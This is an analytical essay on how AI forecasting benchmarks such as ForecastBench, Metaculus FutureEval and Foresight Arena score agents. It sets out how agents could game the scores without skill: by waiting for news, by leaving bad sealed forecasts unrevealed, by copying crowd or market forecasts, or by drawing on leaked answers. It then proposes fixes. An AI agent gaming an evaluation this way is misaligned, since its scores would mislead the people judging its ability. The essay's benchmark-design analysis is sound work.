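ForecastBench regularly gives AI models new questions of two kinds, which Epoch AI describes as "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and "dataset" questions generated from databases. Market questions keep their own resolution dates, while each dataset question has several fixed horizons. The fixed horizons avoid the problem, provided the benchmark scores every question at its horizon.

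Market questions are harder to handle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says that ForecastBench scored unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, which keeps them in the average but rewards models for copying the crowd. A more recent analysis, *The copier line*, says that superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions carry the same weight in their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. If ForecastBench now counts only resolved market questions, early Yes resolutions could noticeably affect this half of the score. Adjusting for question difficulty wouldn't fix that, because the adjustment applies only to questions already in the score.

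Foresight Arena, a benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, has agents commit to sealed forecasts on about seven Polymarket markets per round. By its published definition, a round's score averages over only the markets that have resolved by scoring time. If one of those markets can resolve Yes at any time, an agent can gain by overstating the probability of Yes on that market, even though the Brier score is proper and every agent answers the same questions. Choosing only markets scheduled to resolve before the scoring date would remove this incentive.

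Dropping questions that resolved early creates the opposite bias. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests language models on the exchange Kalshi, excludes events that resolved more than an hour before the market's listed close. This rule is harmless for a football match with a known finishing time, but in the 1,000-question example it would remove all 200 questions that resolved Yes and make 0% the best forecast for every question left.

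Many AI evaluations use past questions to avoid waiting. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for instance, gives agents only information published before a chosen date and asks them questions that have since resolved. *Pitfalls* warns that including only resolved questions can give away the answer. If an evaluation in 2025 includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", a model that knows it is answering a past question can infer Yes, because No could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. *Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, which is the same remedy as waiting for the scheduled date.

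The choice of forecast date can reintroduce the bias. If an evaluation picks a date at random between a market's opening and its actual resolution, a market that resolves after ten days can only be assigned a date within those ten days. Early forecasts therefore get more weight when the event happens early. Drawing the date from the market's scheduled period, and skipping markets that had already resolved by the drawn date, would avoid this.

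A set of resolved questions has this bias if Yes answers are more common in it than among all the questions originally asked, even if most of its answers are No. *Hindcast* (2026) found that 83% of 3,427 resolved markets ended in No. It then selected 106 Yes and 110 No markets for its test, so that a constant guess would not do well. This selection also penalizes calibrated forecasters, because Yes outcomes make up 49% of the test but only 17% of the resolved markets.

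### Models trained on resolved questions

Developers also train models on resolved questions, and the same selection could teach a model to overestimate the probability of early events. If the training set includes any-time questions that have resolved Yes but leaves out similar ones that are still open, it contains too many Yes answers. A proper scoring rule can't correct this because it can't penalize forecasts on the missing questions.

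No published study seems to have tested for this bias in trained models, so it remains an inference. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) both train models on questions with known outcomes. In the second paper's training set of 7,076 questions, 27.0% resolved Yes, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether early events are overrepresented. Researchers could test for the bias directly by training one copy of a model on every question resolved by a certain date and another only on questions whose deadlines had passed by then, then comparing their forecasts on new any-time questions.

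Some training methods reduce the problem. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) generates questions that resolve three to seven days after the forecast, so a developer can easily wait for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains on prediction market prices and reports better results than with final outcomes, which it attributes to the randomness of individual outcomes. Prices are also available for unresolved questions, so a developer who uses them does not have to exclude those questions.

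## Short answering windows and sealed forecasts

Forecasters gain by waiting only if they can choose which day they answer. An organizer can remove that choice by opening each question briefly and scoring only the forecast that stands at one fixed moment, usually the close. An agent that answers a day after that moment has no forecast to score, even if it has learned more by then.

Under a spot score, a forecast made a minute before the scoring time counts as much as one made a week before. On Metaculus's main site, that time is normally when the Community Prediction becomes visible, so forecasters can't copy it before they are scored.

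### Choosing the moment

Suppose a platform scores the ten-day question once, at the end of a day announced in advance, and gives 0.25 to anyone without a forecast. The table shows the expected Brier scores of the daily forecaster, the latecomer who submits only on Day 10, and a forecaster who learned the Day 6 news on Day 1.

| Day scored | Daily forecaster | Day 10 latecomer | Knew the news on Day 1 |
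|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Day 6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Day 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Scoring at the close of Day 10 gives everyone the same excellent score. Nobody gains by waiting, but the scores don't measure skill, and nobody has a reason to forecast earlier, when readers could still use the answer. The scoring moment therefore has to come before the outcome is nearly known.

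On Day 6, the latecomer loses 0.09 by sticking to its plan. A sensible agent would submit on Day 6 instead and expect 0.16, the same as the daily forecaster. So a spot score removes the benefit of waiting past the scoring moment, but it doesn't reward anyone for starting early.

The forecaster who anticipated the news does better than the others on only one of the three days, day 3. An organizer who wants to measure foresight should score before the important news arrives, while one who wants to measure how well agents interpret news should score just after it. Organizers often can't predict when news will come, so the practical solution is to close the question soon after it opens, while the outcome is still weeks away.

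### How Metaculus runs its bot tournament

Metaculus takes this approach in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night.
2. For the next 90 minutes, bots could research the question and submit forecasts through the site's programming interface. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the page with the season's basic rules, also required a comment explaining the reasoning behind each forecast.
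3. Metaculus kept the forecasts hidden while the question was open.
4. The question closed, and each bot's standing forecast at that moment became the one that counted. Half an hour later, the next question opened.
5. Once the outcome was known, Metaculus calculated each bot's spot Peer score. A bot without a forecast got 0.

Metaculus then added up the scores, giving some questions a lower weight because they were likely to resolve the same way as others.

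All the bots had the same 90 minutes to forecast whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15, so none could wait until March to see whether the company had filed. Each bot was scored on its forecast at the end of the 90 minutes.

The reasoning comments need the same protection as the forecasts, because a rival could infer a probability from them. In its 2024 rules, Metaculus said it would publish comments after a question closed. Those rules also barred developers from previewing a bot's forecasts on open questions and then changing the bot. Short windows at all hours make that ban harder to break, since a developer would have to be awake and act before the window closed. Bots could still copy forecasts from outside the tournament, because the 2024 rules let them use public forecasts from other platforms and from Metaculus itself.

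Ten professional human forecasters answered about a third of the spring questions and had three days for each. The bots' 90-minute window came at the end of those three days, so Metaculus could score people and bots at the same moment. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

### What short windows cost

Technical failures do more harm when the answering window is short. A two-hour outage reduces an agent's coverage of a 60-day question by 0.14%, but in this tournament it can make the agent miss a question entirely. Metaculus's own bots answered an average of 307 of the season's 327 questions. Wilson attributes the gaps to problems such as provider outages and badly formatted responses. A developer who ran a bot only during an eight-hour working day would miss about two-thirds of the questions.

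Giving 0 for a missed question also leaves weak bots with their usual incentive under Peer scoring to skip questions. On numeric questions, bots can avoid a bad score by accident, because Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. Wilson acknowledges that bots therefore aren't penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts.

The latest season with published results ran over the summer of 2026. Metaculus planned no new question types or similar changes for it, and said its normal FutureEval tournaments still did not require bots to update their forecasts. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that 274 bots competed. FutureSearch, which entered one of them, describes a summer question about the level of norovirus in US wastewater on August 1. Forecasting closed before that date, and the bot then had to wait for its score. Developers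 could join mid-season with 0 points, but could not answer closed questions.

Metaculus also runs a $1,000 tournament called MiniBench every two weeks. Each has about 60 questions, which Metaculus writes and resolves automatically, so developers get results much sooner than in the main tournament.

### Sealing a forecast

Metaculus can hide forecasts because it stores them on its own server, and participants trust it not to leak or alter them. Foresight Arena keeps its records on a public blockchain so that nobody has to trust an organizer. An agent's rivals can see anything it writes there, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a commit-reveal procedure.

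In each round, an agent chooses a probability for every market, then generates a random 32-byte secret, called a salt. It puts the round number, the probabilities and the salt through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent posts the fingerprint before the deadline.

After the deadline, the forecaster publishes the probabilities and the salt. The contract, a program on the blockchain that enforces the rules, uses them to recompute the fingerprint and accepts the forecast only if the result matches the fingerprint submitted earlier. It later calculates the Brier score using outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's markets.

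The random 32-byte salt stops rivals from guessing the contents. Without it, a rival with an ordinary computer could fingerprint every possible set of answers and look for the match. If an agent forecasts seven markets and always uses multiples of 5%, for example, there are only about 1.8 billion possible sets.

Anyone can check from the public record that a forecast existed before the deadline and that the agent did not change it afterward. But there is no evidence yet of how real agents behave under the procedure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov promise results from a live evaluation of five leading models in their paper's introduction, but they explain in the results section that the numbers come from a simulation and the model names are placeholders.

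### Waiting until the last ten minutes

Foresight Arena comes with a reference agent that developers can copy. It runs lightweight checks for new rounds but starts its intensive research only when the deadline is 600 seconds away. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose this timing to keep the agent's information as fresh as possible, and they advise other developers to do the same because an advantage over the market disappears quickly.

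Waiting therefore still gives an agent an advantage inside a window. An agent can commit only once per round, so one that seals its forecast at the start cannot change it, while an equally good agent that waits can use any news that arrives before the deadline. The design still fails the test of two honest forecasters with the same information, though on a much smaller scale than an open-ended question does.

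The expected gain from waiting depends on the length of the window, because it equals the expected squared change in belief. Suppose a question starts at 50% and becomes certain after 60 days, with information arriving at a steady rate. Waiting the full 60 days gains 0.25 in expectation. Waiting until the end of a one-week window gains about 0.029, and a one-day window 0.004. With a 90-minute window, the gain is less than 0.0003, which is too small to matter in almost any ranking.

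News comes in jumps, so even in a 90-minute window, late forecasters have an advantage if a central bank announces its interest rate halfway through. An organizer should check the calendar and close the question before any scheduled announcement.

Letting agents replace their forecasts until the close also helps. On Metaculus, only the forecast standing at the close counts, so a bot can submit immediately and revise later if something happens. Submitting early doesn't put it at a disadvantage, and it still has a forecast in place if its model provider fails in the last ten minutes. Foresight Arena could offer the same benefit by letting agents post a new fingerprint at any time before the deadline. Running the research twice would still cost more than running it once at the end, but few agents would need to run it twice if the window were short.

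### Agents that commit but don't reveal

Commit-reveal also lets an agent decide after the deadline whether to open its sealed forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for leaving one sealed. If unopened forecasts drop out of the record, an agent can improve its average by leaving its worst forecasts sealed.

Their contract reads the outcomes only after the reveal period ends, but Polymarket prices keep moving during that period, and anyone can watch them. Suppose an agent seals an honest forecast of 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. During the reveal period, news moves the probability to 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The forecast now has an expected score of 0.18 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. If the agent reveals only in the first case, its revealed forecasts average 0.18.

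In Foresight Arena, an agent must reveal all of its forecasts for a round or none of them, which makes selective disclosure less effective but doesn't eliminate its advantage. If seven independent markets all behave like this one, and the agent reveals only when at least four have moved in its favor, its expected score is 0.221, which is 0.019 higher than if it revealed every time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov put the difference between a well-calibrated language model and the market at roughly 0.02, so selective disclosure could improve a score about as much as real skill does.

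The problem gets worse if a question's outcome becomes known before the reveal deadline. An agent could then seal a forecast of 100% on every question, reveal only the forecasts on questions that resolved Yes, and earn a perfect record. As with averaging up to resolution, the weight on a score depends on the outcome, and in this case scores on questions that resolve No get zero weight.

An unrevealed forecast should receive the worst possible Brier score, 1, on every market it covers. A score of 0.25 would be too lenient, because an agent that sealed 90% and then saw the event ruled out would score 0.81 by revealing and so would prefer to withhold. With a score of 1, revealing is never worse than withholding. The same score worked badly for blank days, where it mainly produced 50% placeholders, but here the agent has already made its forecast and can no longer change it. Agents that commit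 nothing should still get 0.25, because a score of 1 would bring the placeholders back.

A harsh penalty for not revealing a forecast hurts honest agents whose servers fail after they submit the sealed version. The organizer can allow several days for revealing, and the extra time gives nobody an advantage as long as hiding a forecast never scores better than revealing it.

Another fix takes the decision to disclose a forecast away from the agent. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes a system in which the network encrypts a submission so that it stays sealed until a set time and can then be opened without the participant. It relies on Drand, a public service that publishes random values on a fixed schedule. Bittensor uses this system to stop participants who rate others' work from copying each other's ratings, but sealed forecasts could work in the same way.

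Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also mention adding deposits in the future. Agents could lose their deposit if they failed to reveal a forecast, but this would deter hiding only if the deposit was worth more to the agent's operator than a better record. For most contests, a private server run by a trusted organizer is simpler than any of these fixes, because the organizer already holds every forecast and doesn't need agents to reveal them later.

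### Schedules and late entries on AI benchmarks

Other live AI benchmarks also use questions whose answers don't exist yet, but on different schedules. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports that ForecastBench releases questions every two weeks and that FutureX collects questions about upcoming events from 195 websites. The paper tests its models on both benchmarks and averages its FutureX results over three weekly sets. Prophet Arena collects events continuously.

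| Contest | Schedule | Which forecast counts |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | A question every two hours, open for 90 minutes | The one standing at the close |
| Foresight Arena | Rounds of about seven markets | One sealed forecast per round |
| ForecastBench | New questions every two weeks | A forecast for that question set |
| FutureX | Weekly sets | An answer for that week's set |
| Prophet Arena | Continuous collection | Forecasts from several times before resolution |

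Batches of questions are easy to score fairly if everyone answers by the same deadline. But if a benchmark gives participants a week to respond, an agent that answers on the last day has nearly a week more of news than one that answers on the first. A continuous benchmark has to record the time of every forecast and compare only those made at the same time. Otherwise, agents with newer information will appear more skilled.

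A developer whose model comes out after a batch has closed has to wait for the next one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that systems tested at different times answer different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A model might score well only because that month's questions were easy.

Metaculus deals with this on a separate leaderboard, where it runs the major models itself with one simple prompt. It compares models in pairs on the questions both have answered and combines the results into a skill score, with GPT-4o set to 0. New models can therefore join at any time without answering old questions. Metaculus counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because performance tends to worsen as the training data gets older. The models must share enough questions for a chain of comparisons to link the newest model to those Metaculus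 no longer runs.

### Answers that leak into late forecasts

A forecast made after the outcome is public can contain the answer even if the developer is honest, because the model may have learned it in training or the agent may find it while searching. Giving a late entrant the old questions and asking it to ignore everything that has happened since would be more convenient, but it would not remove this risk.

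*Yesterday's Tomorrows* shows how much work it takes to prevent this. Its benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions that agents answer as if the date were July 1, 2026. Agents can search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as screened live web pages.

A page with an old listed date can contain newer text, so filtering by date isn't enough. FABench therefore uses a model that isn't shown the question to check whether all of a page's current text was public before July 1. The benchmark withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. It also hides the search engine's titles and summaries, because the engine generates them at the time of the search and they can reflect later events. The order of search results can also leak information, because later events make some old pages rank higher.

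When the researchers repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more careful reasoning, they found 14 that disclosed later information but had passed the quicker review. At that rate, an agent that opened 20 pages would see at least one such page about 9% of the time, though the page might not answer the agent's question.

No search filter can remove what a model learned in training. To check whether the models had memorized the outcomes, the researchers tested them without any tools. The best one had a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, and the researchers concluded that none of the models appeared to have memorized the outcomes. They are probably right, but the test is weak, because a model that had memorized 19% of the outcomes and forecast 50% on every other question would get the same score.

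A live deadline avoids these problems if someone other than the developer records when each forecast arrived. The organizer's server or a public blockchain can do this, but a date in the developer's own files proves very little. A timestamp shows only when a forecast was made, so the deadline must also come before the answer is published, though the event may already have happened. For example, UK growth in the second quarter could still be a FABench question on July 1, after the quarter had ended, because the official estimate came out on August 13.

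If the organizer runs the agents on its own servers, as Metaculus does for its leaderboard, developers can't choose when their agents answer. The organizer can start every agent at the same time with the same search tools. However, developers have to hand over their systems, or at least let the organizer call them, and the organizer pays for the computing. For late entries, running the agents is also the only way to control what they read, although it can't erase what they learned in training.

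### Random and undisclosed moments

An organizer can keep a question open for weeks and score forecasts at a single moment without telling forecasters which one. Suppose the platform picks one of the ten days at random and gives a score of 0.25 to anyone without a forecast on that day. The daily forecaster's expected score is 0.190 and the Day 10 latecomer's is 0.226. Averaging over all ten days would give the same expected scores, because each day has a one-tenth chance of being picked instead of a one-tenth weight in the average. A forecaster who cares only about the expected score therefore has the same incentive to start early and keep updating as under averaging.

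The main drawback of random-day scoring is noise. For the daily forecaster, the standard deviation of the score on one such question is about 0.17 if a random day counts and about 0.10 if the platform averages over all ten. A contest with random-day scoring would therefore need roughly three times as many questions to measure that forecaster equally precisely. Using the same random day for everyone reduces the noise in comparisons between forecasters. It is also fairer, since otherwise one agent might be scored on Day 2 and another on Day 9.

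An organizer that runs the agents itself can get a more precise average score from the same number of runs by asking each question at one random moment. With 1,000 runs per agent, it could ask the same 100 questions on all ten days or ask 1,000 questions on one random day each. The standard error of the average score is about 0.010 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, as long as the organizer can find 1,000 good questions whose outcomes are independent.

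The organizer must draw the day from the question's whole scheduled life, as with forecast dates for past questions. If the question has already resolved by that day, the platform should give everyone a fixed score instead of drawing again.

A secret snapshot time is riskier if the organizer chooses it instead of drawing it at random. If a benchmark always takes its snapshot on a Friday, operators will notice after a few rounds and do their research on Thursday night. Participants also have to trust the organizer not to pick a time that suits a favorite. The organizer can settle both concerns by setting the time with a random value that a service like Drand publishes after the question closes, so that nobody, including the organizer, can know the time in advance.

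### What happens to updating

When forecasts count only at a single announced moment, forecasters have no reason to revise them afterward. That is fine for a benchmark that only measures skill, but the norovirus forecasts in FutureEval could be out of date well before August 1. Astral Codex Ten's contest, which takes a single snapshot in January, has the same limitation on a larger scale. Metaculus reserves updating for other contests, such as its $7,500 Market Pulse tournaments, in which bots have to revise their forecasts throughout a question's life.

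An organizer who wants both fair timing and current forecasts can ask the same question in several rounds, each with its own short window and score. If the ten-day question has rounds on Days 2, 6 and 9, and a missed round scores 0.25, an agent that submits an updated forecast in every round has an expected average score of 0.19. An agent that submits 50% in the first round and repeats it has an expected score of 0.25, and one that waits for the last round has an expected score of 0.22. Updating therefore improves the expected score by 0.06 compared with repeating the first forecast, and skipping rounds never gives an honest, well-calibrated agent a better expected score. If the question resolves before the last round, the organizer should still divide by the planned number of rounds, for the same reason that a time average needs a fixed length.

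Repeated rounds cost more to run, and they provide less evidence about skill than the same number of new questions. Nothing happens between Days 1 and 5, so five rounds in that period would test the same belief against the same outcome five times. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a contest needs about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect an agent that beats the market's Brier score by 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. Both figures assume independent outcomes, but repeated forecasts of one event share the same outcome. A benchmark for ranking agents should therefore spend most of its budget on new questions, while a platform whose readers follow particular events should spend a larger share on repeated rounds.

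## Scores measured against a crowd or market forecast

Raw Brier scores are comparable when every agent answers the same questions at the same moment. Many platforms let agents choose their questions and timing, so organizers score each forecast by how far it beats a crowd forecast or market price. This removes credit for answering easy questions and for being nearly certain when everyone else is too, but agents can still gain an advantage by copying the crowd or reacting to news before the crowd does.

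### What the subtraction removes

Let q be the true probability, p the forecaster's report and c the crowd forecast. Both expected Brier scores contain the same unavoidable penalty, q(1 − q), which cancels when the platform subtracts one from the other:

Expected lead over the crowd = (c − q)² − (p − q)²

An honest forecaster who knows the true probability q expects to outscore the crowd's forecast c by (c − q)², the square of the crowd's error. If everyone gives a 99% chance that a prime minister will still be in office next Friday, nobody gains by submitting 99%. A latecomer who submits 99% on Day 10 of the ten-day question also gains nothing if the crowd has reached 99% by then.

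Subtracting the crowd's score also removes much of the luck, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the forecaster says 80%, and the crowd says 75%. The forecaster's own Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.24, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

Subtracting the crowd's score keeps the rule proper because, as Sempere and Lawsen note, the forecaster can't control that score. A forecaster does have some control if the crowd average includes their own forecast, because a better forecast then also improves the score it has to beat. With n people in the average, the best report lies 1/(n + 1) of the way from the forecaster's belief to the average of the others. A forecaster who believes 80%, in a group of three where the other two average 40%, should report 70%. In a group of 100 where the others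 also average 40%, the best report is 79.6%. Leaving each forecaster out of their own comparison removes the problem, and Metaculus does this in both its Peer score and the older Relative score.

Forecasters can also influence the crowd by sharing information with it. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told the researchers they had commented less after realizing they were better off not sharing. If forecasts are public and only the final one counts, an agent that knows something the others don't should submit at the last minute, so that no one has time to copy it. Time averaging penalizes that delay, because the agent gives up its advantage over the crowd on every day it waits.

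### Why copying beats the average forecaster

A forecaster who knows nothing about a question can still expect to beat the average forecaster by submitting the average forecast. Sempere and Lawsen's proof rests on the convexity of squared error. If m is the average forecast, the exact relationship is

average of (pᵢ − X)² = (m − X)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so the copier's advantage is guaranteed. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, a fourth who submits their average, 60%, beats their mean Brier score by 0.027 whether or not the event happens. Under the Peer score, the copier gets about +4 if the event happens and +10 if it doesn't.

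A forecaster who copies the crowd forecast scores exactly zero if the platform subtracts the crowd forecast's score, as Metaculus's Relative score did with the median. Metaculus replaced that score partly because the crowd forecast was so hard to beat that most people had negative scores, which many found demoralizing. Peer scores average zero by design, so they are less discouraging for the typical forecaster, but they also reward people who copy.

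Copying also makes the crowd forecast less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy the crowd on many questions rarely come back to update. Suppose ten forecasters, five of them copiers, all give 60%, and news then justifies 95%. If only the other five update, the average rises only to 77.5%.

### Hiding the crowd forecast

Metaculus added a hidden period to its tournaments in November 2021, concealing the crowd forecast for the first part of each question. Metaculus (2022) explained that a simple bot copying the median on every question would have won its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize money. It also warned that if the bot's owner shared it with ten friends, the bots would take most of the pool. The 15% figure implies that ten such bots would have taken about 64%.

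In the post's example, three forecasters and a copying bot compete in a $1,000 tournament. Hiding the median for the first half of each question leaves the bot with $68, about half of what it would otherwise win. If only the hidden period counts toward coverage, the bot wins nothing, because it has no forecast then.

A smarter bot could submit 50% while the median is hidden and copy the median once it is revealed. Using data from two tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question would have put this bot in the bottom half of the rankings, with very little prize money. That result is less reassuring now, because a bot can get a reasonable first forecast from a cheap language model instead of guessing 50%, and then copy the median.

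Hiding the crowd forecast for a short period also does little to reduce copying under time-averaged Peer scores. If the forecast is hidden for the first three days of a 30-day question, a copier that waits for it to appear still gets 90% of the usual gain. Because prizes depend on the squared total, the copier gets about 81% of its usual prize.

A leaderboard that counts only the last forecast made before the hidden period ends would avoid this. Metaculus suggested one in a review of its scoring, and noted that the method "does not reward finding stale questions", meaning questions where the crowd forecast doesn't yet reflect the news. The hidden period lasts two or three days by default, so forecasters would also make most of their forecasts well before the outcome was known.

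Metaculus could stop copying on its own site by never showing the crowd forecast, but it wants to give the public accurate probabilities. Even if it hid the forecast, agents could copy a market price from elsewhere.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench gives the current market forecast to models on its Tournament leaderboard but not to those on its Baseline leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the market's exact number. A raw Brier score would credit GPT-4.5 with the market's accuracy, but subtracting the market's score would leave it with almost no credit.

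### When the crowd is slow

Suppose the crowd stands at 60% on a 30-day question when news arrives that justifies 95%. The crowd takes a day to react, but a bot updates at once. On the log scale that Metaculus uses, the bot's expected lead for that day is

100 × [0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40)] = 33.3

Averaged over 30 days, this gain is 1.1 points. To gain as much, a forecaster would have to correctly say 67% for the whole month while the crowd said 60%. The bot can simply copy the crowd on the other 29 days.

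| How the platform scores the question | Expected gain from reacting a day sooner |
|---|---|
| Average over 30 days | 1.1 |
| Average over 10 days | 3.3 |
| Spot score on the day of the news | 33.3 |
| Spot score on any other day | 0 |

When a platform scores forecasters against the crowd, a day without a forecast scores zero, so an agent can wait for news before entering a question without penalty. It can scan hundreds of questions and enter only those where the crowd forecast is out of date. A time-averaged relative score therefore still rewards an agent for choosing when to forecast, even though waiting for certainty no longer helps.

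The gain shrinks quickly when other bots read the same news. If the crowd catches up in an hour, being first adds less than 0.05 points on this question. Fast bots therefore gain most when they compete with people who check a question every few days.

Peer scores create a longer-lasting version of the problem because they compare each forecaster with everyone else's standing forecast, including forecasts that people have abandoned. Suppose six of ten other forecasters enter 60% and never return, while the other four update to 95%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its crowd forecast, which might also move to 95%. A bot that copies it would then expect to gain about 20 Peer points a day until the question closes. If that lasts for the second half of the question, copying alone gives the bot an expected score of about +10.

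Subtracting the score of a recency-weighted crowd forecast would remove this gain. Most forecasters would then have negative scores again, but that matters much less in a contest for bots than on a site that depends on volunteers.

### Is fast updating a skill?

Good Judgment Open's leaderboards for sets of questions subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's and carry old forecasts forward. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Lewis (2023) considers the result partly a measure of activity, because a forecaster who usually beats the crowd scores better by answering more questions and answering sooner. Lewis describes a "hair trigger" for updating a couple of days before everyone else as a way to turn activity into accuracy on the site.

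In the comments under *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, one reader imagined two election forecasters, Alice, who updates daily with the latest polls, and Bob, who updates monthly. The reader argued that comparing their average daily Brier scores makes no sense and suggested using only the days on which both made a forecast. Another replied that if an important poll comes out and only Alice updates, she is the better forecaster and deserves the better score. Someone who looks at their forecasts on a random day should trust hers more.

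Both are right, because they want the score for different purposes. A public platform needs forecasts that are good on whatever day a reader visits, so it should reward Alice for keeping her forecasts current. An employer choosing between Alice and Bob needs to know who would do better with the same information and the same reason to update. As the first reader pointed out, Bob may simply lack motivation, and the employer could fix that by paying him.

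A third reader argued that frequency shouldn't matter much if people forecast on random days, which is true under a score that ignores blank days. On the ten-day question, someone who submits once, on a random day, has an expected Brier score of 0.190, the same as someone who updates daily. The scores match only because starting late improves the one-time forecaster's expected score by exactly as much as not updating worsens it. If the platform fills blank days with 0.25, the one-time forecaster's expected score rises to 0.235.

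Some updating takes no judgement. In another example from the comments, an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year. Alice correctly says 20% and never updates, while Bob starts too high at 30% but lowers his forecast steadily as time passes. The reader who proposed the example hadn't checked the figures, but they support it. If the event doesn't happen, Bob's average Brier score is 0.03 and Alice's is 0.04. Bob's expected score is also better, by about 0.0075, if the event is equally likely on any day and the platform fixes its weights in advance.

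Platforms could remove this advantage by letting people submit a forecast that falls automatically over time, as one reader suggested. Alice would then lose points only when she missed real news.

The debate also raises a question about the earlier finding that frequent updaters are more accurate. If researchers carry old forecasts forward, someone who forecasts every day could score better than someone who forecasts only on Sundays, without making better forecasts on Sundays. One reader had taken the finding to mean that the daily forecaster's Sunday forecasts are better.

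How quickly an AI agent updates its forecast mostly depends on how often its operator pays for a news check. A benchmark meant to compare models should therefore score them at the same moment, with sealed rounds if necessary. A platform that wants current probabilities has good reason to reward speed, as prediction markets do by paying whoever corrects the price first. It should still report accuracy at shared moments separately, so that readers can distinguish forecasting skill from frequent updating.

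### The Alpha Score

Foresight Arena compares agents with Polymarket. Its Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so higher is better. Suppose the market price is 60% and the agent forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the agent's Alpha is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it doesn't, its Alpha is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An agent that submits the market price gets zero.

Within a round, all agents forecast the same markets, so subtracting the market's score doesn't change their ranking. The Alpha Score is more useful for comparing agents that entered different rounds and for testing whether any of them forecasts more accurately than the market.

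That test needs a lot of questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the score on one market has a standard deviation of 2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)), where b is the market price. They assume that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and that outcomes are evenly balanced, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. Their sample size for an edge of 0.02 follows from requiring an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

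n = (2.49 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 350 forecasts

An edge of 0.02 is large. An agent that always differs from the market by 15 points and is exactly right every time has an edge of only 0.0225.

Their figure of about 1,400 forecasts for an edge of 0.01 still assumes a 15-point difference from the market, which means the agent overshoots. For example, it might forecast 65% when the market is at 50% and the true probability is about 61%. An agent with the same edge that is exactly right would differ from the market by about 10 points and need only about 620 forecasts. The required number therefore depends on both the size of the edge and how the agent gets it.

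Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version of the benchmark could score only the markets where an agent meaningfully disagrees with the price. This would let agents decide which questions count. Suppose the benchmark adds up the scores on all markets where the disagreement is at least 10 points. An agent that believes 58% when the market says 50% scores nothing for reporting 58%. Reporting 60% gives it an expected score of 0.006, so the rule is no longer proper.

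### Which market price to subtract

The Alpha Score also depends on when the organizer records the market price. Suppose a round opens with the price at 50%. News later moves the true probability to 80% or 20%, and the price catches up before the deadline. Three agents forecast using only information that the price will soon reflect. The first submits 50% at the start, the second copies the price at the deadline, and the third reacts to the news before the price moves. The table shows their expected Alpha Scores.

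| Price the organizer subtracts | Submits at the start | Copies at the deadline | Reacts before the price moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when the round opens | 0 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Price when the agent submits | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Price at the deadline | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring forecasts against an old market price rewards late submission. The second agent appears to beat the market by 0.09, but it has only copied a newer price. In general, the expected gain from copying is the average squared change in the price since the organizer recorded it.

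Recording the price when each agent submits removes that gain but lets agents choose the price they have to beat. An agent can watch thousands of markets and submit only when news has made a price stale. In a market with little trading, the agent might not have to be quick.

Foresight Arena records the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers at the deadline for commitments. Copying an earlier price then gives no advantage, and neither does using a stale one unless it is still stale at the deadline. But an agent that commits early is scored against a price that reflects news it couldn't have used. On the 60-day question from the discussion of short windows, a week of news improves the expected score by about 0.029, so an agent that matched the market at the start of a one-week round would expect an Alpha of about −0.029. That deficit is larger than the 0.02 edge the benchmark is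 meant to detect. This gives agents another reason to wait until the last ten minutes, as Foresight Arena's reference agent does.

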